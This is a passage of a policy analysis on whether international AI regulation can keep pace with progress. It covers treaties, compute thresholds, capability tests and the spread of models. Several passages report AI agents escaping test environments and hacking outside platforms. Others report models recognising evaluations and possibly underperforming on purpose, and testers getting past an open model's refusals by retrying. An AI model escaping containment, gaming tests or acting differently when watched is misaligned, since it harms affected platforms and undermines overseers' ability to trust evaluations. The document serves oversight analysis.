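The hardest argument was over private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover them by default. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. The EU gave way because it wanted many countries to join. Each state must still address the risks from other companies, but it may do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

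The Biden administration signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify it. The Europeans may therefore have weakened the treaty to gain a member that never joins. This fits Leicht's prediction better than anything in the history of the AI Act, but an election was the cause, and the bargain became outdated only after the treaty was signed. A shorter negotiation would have helped only if the United States had also ratified the treaty before the change of government.

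The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October it was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). If four more signatories ratify in December 2026, the convention will take effect on 1 April 2027, five years after the negotiating committee first met.

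Some governments may be in no hurry to ratify. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay, notes that a state earns credit for supporting the treaty as soon as it signs. Ratification takes work at home, and once the treaty entered into force, members would meet regularly to interpret it and watch how others apply it. Hoxtell still expects enough states to ratify eventually.

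#### What governments wanted two years later

By then, governments had other worries. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. In September, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could wipe out humanity, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

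On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The table compares the appeal's requests with the treaty text in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

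| Request in September 2026 | Nearest provision in the convention |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | States require tests before first use "where appropriate" |
| Independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks | States set up independent national oversight, but outside evaluators gain no right to examine a model |
| Shared reports of serious incidents | States exchange useful information "as appropriate", with no duty to report a particular incident |
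| A UN institution that sets standards and enables verification | A conference of members makes recommendations and reads states' own reports; it has no inspectors |
| Meetings of states when AI crosses set capability thresholds | The conference meets whenever necessary or when a majority of members ask; the text sets no thresholds |

The convention covers several of these subjects, but weakly. It also leaves out national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exclusion matters for the 2026 incidents, which happened during testing. The exclusion does not apply to tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that a test in which an AI agent breaks into a company's records is one of these, but the drafters evidently did not have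 such a case in mind.

The convention is still useful because people need a way to contest decisions public authorities make with AI, and it requires states to provide one where the AI system significantly affects human rights. Members could also add a separate agreement on frontier models, since the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Amending the convention itself would be harder because every member must accept the change.

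The convention's broad wording meant that the drafters did not have to rewrite it when the technology changed, but it also made the text less precise. A judge can apply a principle such as human dignity to a system nobody foresaw, but an inspector needs to know which models to test and what counts as failing, and the convention specifies neither. A regulator might reasonably state its purposes in broad treaty language and put its tests somewhere easier to revise.

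### China's rules on generated content

China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its official term for AI-generated or AI-altered content such as deepfakes, on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules required providers to label synthetic content and tell users about it (Neuillé, 2025, *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*). Few people outside specialist circles used the term "deep synthesis", and Neuillé argues that the rules were too basic for a technology that millions were suddenly using. The Cyberspace Administration of China adopted a second set of rules in May 2023, under the more familiar name "generative AI". They took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after the first set was issued.

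Neuillé calls this a striking example of rapid obsolescence. On his account, China hoped to establish itself as an early leader in AI regulation, and by that standard the 2022 rules did badly. But the 2023 measures built on them. The vocabulary changed, but the labelling duty remained, with the new measures requiring providers to label generated images and video in the way the 2022 rules set out.

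China had rules on generative AI in force eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply after two years and eight months. If the aim was to have suitable rules in place soon after the technology changed, China did well. Early rules that soon become outdated can still be useful if regulators can correct them just as quickly, though companies then have to adapt to two sets of rules in a year.

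Neuillé notes that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, also updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 to keep it relevant. The Council of Europe was still negotiating its treaty then, and the treaty's definition matches the OECD's new one almost word for word. If the negotiators had signed a year earlier, they would have needed every member's consent to make the same change.

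### From regional rules to a global regulator

The EU could rewrite the AI Act during negotiations because it already had the institutions to do so. The Commission's proposal remained under consideration while opinions shifted, the Council and Parliament had a set procedure for settling their differences, and no single government could veto the result. China's regulator did not need any other country's consent. States founding a global regulator would have no such institutions, and one important government could end the talks by leaving. The AI Act shows that lawmakers can adapt to a large technical change during a negotiation, but it is little evidence of whether rival powers could.

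The Council of Europe talks were more like a treaty negotiation between separate countries, but even these were between friendly countries, and China, India and Russia took no part. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi expects UN talks to be harder because the participants disagree about much more. He thinks the UN might well adopt a strong treaty that the leading AI powers decline to join, as the nuclear powers have stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

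All three texts were also finished, so they can't show how often shifting priorities end a negotiation. But they suggest that Leicht's argument is too one-sided, because greater awareness of AI can bring governments closer to an agreement as well as divide them. When European politicians began paying attention to general-purpose AI, they argued fiercely and then added duties. The incidents of 2026 led 22 leaders to ask for international oversight of a kind few heads of government had sought before.

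One part of his mechanism may also weaken with time. AI policy can move from technical advisers to heads of government for the first time only once, and by September 2026 it had done so in many countries, so talks that began now would at least start with leaders involved. Those leaders could still lose elections or decide that jobs matter more than safety. The United States, China, Britain and France were also not among the signatories, although the day before the appeal, senior American and Chinese officials had promised further talks on AI safety.

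Some critics would rather governments enforced the laws they already have. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected to the leaders' appeal because a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions for those responsible. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own rules before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to ban. But they point out that most countries must govern models built abroad, by companies they can neither license nor tax. These countries can restrict what a company sells to their citizens but have little say over how it trains its next model.

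## Rules that technical progress overtakes

Even if governments' goals don't change during a negotiation, they can agree on a rule based on the wrong measure. The main example in AI is the compute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which a developer takes on legal duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. Developers whose models fall below the threshold are mostly exempt.

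### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators would rather act on what a model can do, but they often cannot find that out until the developer has trained it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that after training is too late if the model could do serious harm or be stolen before anyone has tested it. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to set aside the chips.

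Outsiders can estimate the figure too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, and might average a third of that in a large training run. At that lower rate, 25,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 95 days, the usual estimate for GPT-4. An inspector with a data centre's records could do the same calculation more accurately.

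The chips are also scarce and expensive. Many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* therefore expected that a regulator could focus on five to ten very large companies and leave universities and start-ups alone.

| Measure | Line (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
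|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties have applied to new models since August 2025 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI (October 2023) | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category if other evidence justifies it. California defines a frontier model by training compute alone, though the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI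 laws.

California's legislators recognized that their threshold could become outdated. *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further laws.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how many fewer. They used results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related capability to compute with the equation

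C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods behind it. The constant k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. To estimate it, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since Meta had trained the models in a generation the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

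Guest's central estimate for negotiating an AI agreement was four years. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations would by then need 1,296 (6^4) times fewer, or about 7.7 × 10^22. A model with that capability could fall below even the 10^23 operations that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

This calculation assumes a constant rate, and other measurements give slower rates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites later work that found a threefold fall each year from 2012 to 2023.

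| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | What a 10^26 capability needs after four years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4 years 5 months |
| 3 times | Work on 2012–23, cited by MIRI | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1 year 3 months |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1 year 1 month |

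California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so the last column also shows how long a capability that starts at California's threshold stays above the EU's. At the slowest rate, the EU's threshold would still cover that capability after a four-year negotiation. But that rate comes from image recognition before large language models and is probably too slow for today's systems.

All of these rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the newest Llama generation gave a much lower k than the two older ones, which they could not explain. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally for small and large training runs. MIRI's post, which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the initial training, puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year. That estimate may partly reflect a few models, such as Grok 3,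 whose developers seem to have used a lot of compute for the capability they achieved. Such a rate would also be hard to sustain. After four years at sixteenfold, a capability that had needed 10^26 operations would need 1.5 × 10^21, less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019.

Progress may also be speeding up, because AI now does part of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied this inside Anthropic in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. A treaty drafter who relied on the average rate of the past few years could therefore set a threshold that becomes outdated sooner than planned.

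### More computation when the model answers

A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. The model might write out many intermediate steps, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that this technique had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

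Neither the EU's compute threshold nor California's includes the operations a model uses to answer questions. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it as a chatbot that replies at once. A year later, the company offers the same model with a hundred times as much computation for each question. The model may now solve problems it used to get wrong, but its training compute hasn't changed, so California's law still doesn't treat it as a frontier model.

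Models that reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, found that they brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, with the frontier advancing 14 points a year on its capabilities index, against 6 for the rest. Computation at answering time explains only part of this, since over the same few months developers also made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. California's law does count the operations used in that stage, so a developer who expanded it enough would eventually cross the law's threshold.

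For a time, companies had less reason to make the initial training run larger, because chips were scarce and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of initial training, by the publication Transformer's calculation. OpenAI used less than it had for the previous model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's researchers expected the runs to grow again with GPT-6, so a compute threshold could regain some of its accuracy.

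### What a regulator designed in 2023 would have missed

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that compute and capability had diverged at his company. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability.

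If states had started talks as soon as OpenAI's founders proposed an international regulator in May 2023, they might well have copied the American threshold of 10^26 operations that autumn. The threshold was about five times the estimate for GPT-4, so it would have seemed a sensible way to cover the next generation of models and nothing older. A regulator that opened in 2026, after an unusually quick three years, would have had no authority over most of that year's Claude models, some of which were among the most capable in the world.

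Kaplan writes that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on those estimates could have believed that its compute threshold covered models it did not, and companies would have had no duty to correct the mistake about a model below the threshold. Such a regulator needs the power to ask for compute figures from developers who claim to be exempt.

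California's law now has this problem. Anthropic has presumably trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, which would make it a frontier developer and require it to publish a safety framework. But the law requires a report on a new model only if that model itself exceeds the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so the public has lost little so far. The law would not compel a less open company to publish them for models below the threshold.

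The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations has held up better than California's 10^26. The EU's definition covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but California's does not. However, some recent Claude models used far less than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. They may therefore fall below the EU's threshold too.

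Moving the threshold is difficult because regulators have used it for two purposes that require moving it in opposite directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a threshold that rises over time so that it covers only the few largest models. That makes sense if the purpose is to study the newest models. If the purpose is to control a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Each reduction brings in more developers, many of whose models are harmless. If a treaty fixes one number without stating its purpose, later officials will have no guide to which way to move it.

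Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss among other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and a lower figure is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms. However, it does not reflect the effects of later reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported by IT之家, shows how much reinforcement learning matters.

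| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the figures are not perfectly comparable, since the tests behind the index used different settings. But Radar Digital also compares models from a single company. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

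Kaplan adds that a limit on initial training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. A badly chosen measure could therefore push companies towards riskier methods, as well as missing some of their models. Kaplan has a commercial interest in which measure regulators adopt, but that doesn't affect the table.

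### Testing what models can do

A capability threshold is a legal line based on what tests show a model can do. It avoids the problem of efficiency because it applies to a dangerous model however the developer made it. Many developers already set such thresholds for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use weapons of mass destruction. To test for this, evaluators might ask novices to simulate the key steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the groups' success rates.

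California's law combines compute and capability thresholds. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, compute determines which developers the law covers, and the large ones must publish the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state therefore doesn't have to test every model, but a dangerous model trained below the compute threshold may never face a mandatory capability test.

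#### How quickly tests wear out

Capability thresholds also become outdated, because models improve until they score near the maximum on the tests. When researchers published MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI, and companies largely stopped reporting results. A score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

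Newer tests have become obsolete faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems had to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had effectively solved the test fifteen months later. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, and in November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ICAO takes two years on average to adopt a standard, which is enough time for three tests like ARC-AGI-3 to become obsolete one after another.

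An easy test of laboratory knowledge is still useful when a model fails it, because a regulator can then be fairly confident that the model can't guide a novice through making a virus. Once every model passes, the test can no longer rule out that danger, and the regulator has to run slower and more expensive trials with human participants. The regulator's costs therefore rise with each generation of models, probably faster than member states raise its budget.

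Capability thresholds are harder to enforce for the most capable models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A threshold such as a month of unaided research might be sensible, but inspectors could not enforce it without tests that long.

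A model's score also depends on how testers run the test. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard one. If a treaty had required a licence for any model that scored above 80%, lawyers could have argued over whether this model needed one. Negotiators would have to specify the tools and computing budget that testers may give a model, and those details would go out of date along with the questions.

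A regulator could partly solve this problem by defining the threshold on a scale that outlasts any single test. Ho and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each benchmark from the results of the models that took it, so a regulator using their method could add new tests and drop old ones while keeping the same scale. But a single score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. They found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and that several did worse on a test that used images. A general score is an even poorer guide to a narrow danger such as skill with pathogens, so a regulator would still need separate tests for each such danger.

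#### Models that recognise a test

A regulator also needs the model to behave in tests as it would in use. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

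Larger recent models misbehave less on Anthropic's automated measure, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. According to IT之家, Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of evaluation makes such results harder to interpret, because a model might behave well partly because it suspects it is being watched.

These results concern behaviour. A capability threshold faces a slightly different risk, that a model does badly on purpose. A high score on a hard test is difficult to fake unless the model has seen the answers, so test awareness does little to undermine evidence that a model is dangerous. It mainly undermines the evidence of safety that a regulator needs before it lets a company release a model. Evaluators can look for signs of deliberate failure by training the model further on the task or examining its internal workings, but both require much deeper access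 than a customer has.

#### Combining measures

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to developing its successors, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies. This would be harder to game than a single number, but it would depend heavily on information that only the developer has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. An international regulator would need a legal right to see such evidence and a way to convince other states without publishing it.

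Compute might still help an agency identify which companies to examine, even if it becomes a weaker indicator of what each model can do. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company needs many chips to do experiments and to run its models for longer on each problem, so its total computing capacity could stay useful as a measure longer than the size of any one training run. The agency could examine every company with a very large cluster and test its best models, regardless of their training compute. It would still miss capable models that smaller developers build or that people download and run themselves.

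California may be moving away from the compute threshold in its AI law. In November 2026, less than eleven months after the law took effect, the state's advisers recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The proposed cap depends on what developers do with a model, so better algorithms would not exempt a company from it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the existing law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and on that view an early revision is partly a success.

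### Whether capability is the right clock

All these rules go out of date as fast as AI's capabilities improve. Some researchers think regulators should pay more attention to the speed of AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for a mistake, and a new version of the model doesn't make any of that much quicker. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of the work in most organisations.

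If they are right, the second premise of the objection is weaker than it looks for a large class of rules. Models might improve enormously between a regulator's proposal and its opening, while the things it governs change much less. An agency that set common standards for AI in medicine, hiring, lending or public administration could take five years to build and still start work while most organisations were working out how to use the technology. The EU's delay of its high-risk duties until December 2027 would also do less damage than the pace of model releases suggests, although companies already use AI to screen job applicants, who are unprotected in the meantime.

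Other tasks require a regulator to keep pace with capability, because slow adoption by organisations doesn't delay the harm. A criminal breaking into computer networks or someone seeking help with a pathogen needs only access to a capable model. Children can start talking to a chatbot on the day a company releases it. Some harm occurs before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and the California announcement refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms.

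AI research is another exception. AI developers are organisations too, but they adopt their own tools unusually fast. METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic suggests the effects there are already large. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. Oversight of how companies use AI to build AI is therefore among the most urgent tasks.

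Slow organisations can also make some dangers worse. If a new model finds flaws in widely used software, attackers can exploit them within days, while a hospital or water company may take months to install the fixes. The slowness that delays AI's economic effects also delays these fixes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. An international body could help by warning governments about new capabilities and coordinating repairs, but it would have to act within days or weeks of a model's appearance to be useful.

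## When the technology spreads beyond reach

A regulator can measure danger correctly and still fail if it can't find the people it is meant to supervise. Diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from the few developers who had it first to many others, makes this more likely because some of the others want to stay hidden.

### Routes of diffusion

The most direct route is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Users can then keep confidential data on their own machines. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, repair safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, all of which the developer of a closed model can do. Users can also often undo the training that makes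 a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Closed models can spread through theft. The published weights of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, are about 1.56 terabytes, so a thief could carry a model that size on a portable drive. Good security might not keep rivals far behind for long. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its secrecy. Ord expects that key ideas about AI would leak even from laboratories as well guarded as Los Alamos.

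Many ideas spread without spying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that researchers read about promising techniques in blog posts or hear of them at parties in San Francisco. Followers also save money by copying proven methods, and the computing needed for a given capability falls every year anyway.

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China is renting foreign computing power equal to 1 million Nvidia H100 chips this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study. That is more than a fifth of the AI computing power the institute estimates China can use. The institute expects the rented amount to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. An inspector who counted only the chips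 in China would miss this rented computing power.

### Distillation and the American accusations

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed route. Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate text from the internet, while a distiller has it imitate another model's answers, which already demonstrate the skills the distiller wants. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Distillation can greatly reduce the computing a developer needs, because American companies now use more than half of theirs for reinforcement learning and related techniques, and a distiller can get some of the results without repeating all that training.

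On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic reported the same month that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

China rejects the charge that its developers distil American models "aggressively and maliciously", in ServerNews's translation. Its embassy called accusations that Moonshot had used distillation and restricted chips "entirely unfounded" (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI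 and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Outsiders disagree about how much distillation has narrowed America's lead over China. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk gives similar figures, with an actual lead of six to seven months and a lead of 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories had no American work to follow. But it attributes the difference to all the ways they follow that work, of which distillation is only one. Brookings adds that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese laboratories' published work.

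If distillation matters even half as much as the institute thinks, a regulator that only visits data centres would miss an important way the technology spreads. The evidence is in the frontier companies' customer records, where a distillation campaign shows up as millions of suspicious requests. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has cut the amount distillers harvest by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, but the company doubts that its measures will keep working. An agency that could compare several companies' records might spot campaigns that no single company would recognise.

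Distillers also need a stronger model to learn from. Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told staff in July that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but was unlikely to let distillers overtake. He has ruled out distillation for ByteDance's models, although the company is falling behind as a result.

### How far behind the open models are

Several groups have estimated the delay between the best closed models and open-weight models of similar ability.

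| Date | What the group compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking skills (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |

The first two figures come from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, advocates open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

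The hacking result is the most worrying for a regulator because it suggests that the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. The institute also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into completely. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed Claude model less than seven months older, but the institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. One attempt cost about $85 with the Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, which didn't get as far. The institute cautions that these results do not show whether open developers can match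 the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. A later British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models at hacking (UK AISI).

Companies in several regions now release open-weight models. The strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The French company Mistral released the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). The American company Thinking Machines followed in November with Inkling 2 Mini, which is small enough for some users to run at home. A regulator that persuaded only Chinese companies to stop publishing weights would therefore slow the spread but not end it.

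Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. In 2023 Hausenloy and Dennis thought frontier AI might run on consumer hardware by the time states had built an international laboratory. That has not happened yet. For now, many users of the largest open models depend on companies that host them, and a regulator could find those companies far more easily than it could find private users.

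The gap may also be widening again. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, as American companies block distillation and the US government restricts access to chips. The forecast rests on a few weeks of news, and part of the current difference in scores comes from a change in the index. Even nine months is short compared with the time states need to negotiate a treaty.

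### What stays concentrated

AI capabilities spread quickly, but a few countries still have most of the computing power needed to create new ones. By Epoch AI's measure of general capability, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU about 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a Korea Times opinion article by a co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect.

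Those shares imply a fivefold American advantage over China, much less than the Institute for Progress's sixteenfold. The institute's figure covers computing for training, so the two figures need not conflict. But estimates of China's total also differ widely. The institute puts it at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million by two independent methods, but describes this as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders don't know how many chips Chinese companies smuggle or rent.

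The largest sites are much easier to see. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI examined one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove. From that they estimated the site's electrical power, and then its number of chips. They checked the power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

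The Horinger site has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The world's largest site had almost exactly that capacity in August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. China therefore looks more than two years behind in the size of its data centres, though its best models are only about half a year behind. Chinese laboratories evidently don't need equal hardware to follow closely, but they might need much more of it to lead, particularly if American companies found ways to stop them learning from American models.

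Huawei cannot quickly make up the difference. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that all the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips require. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

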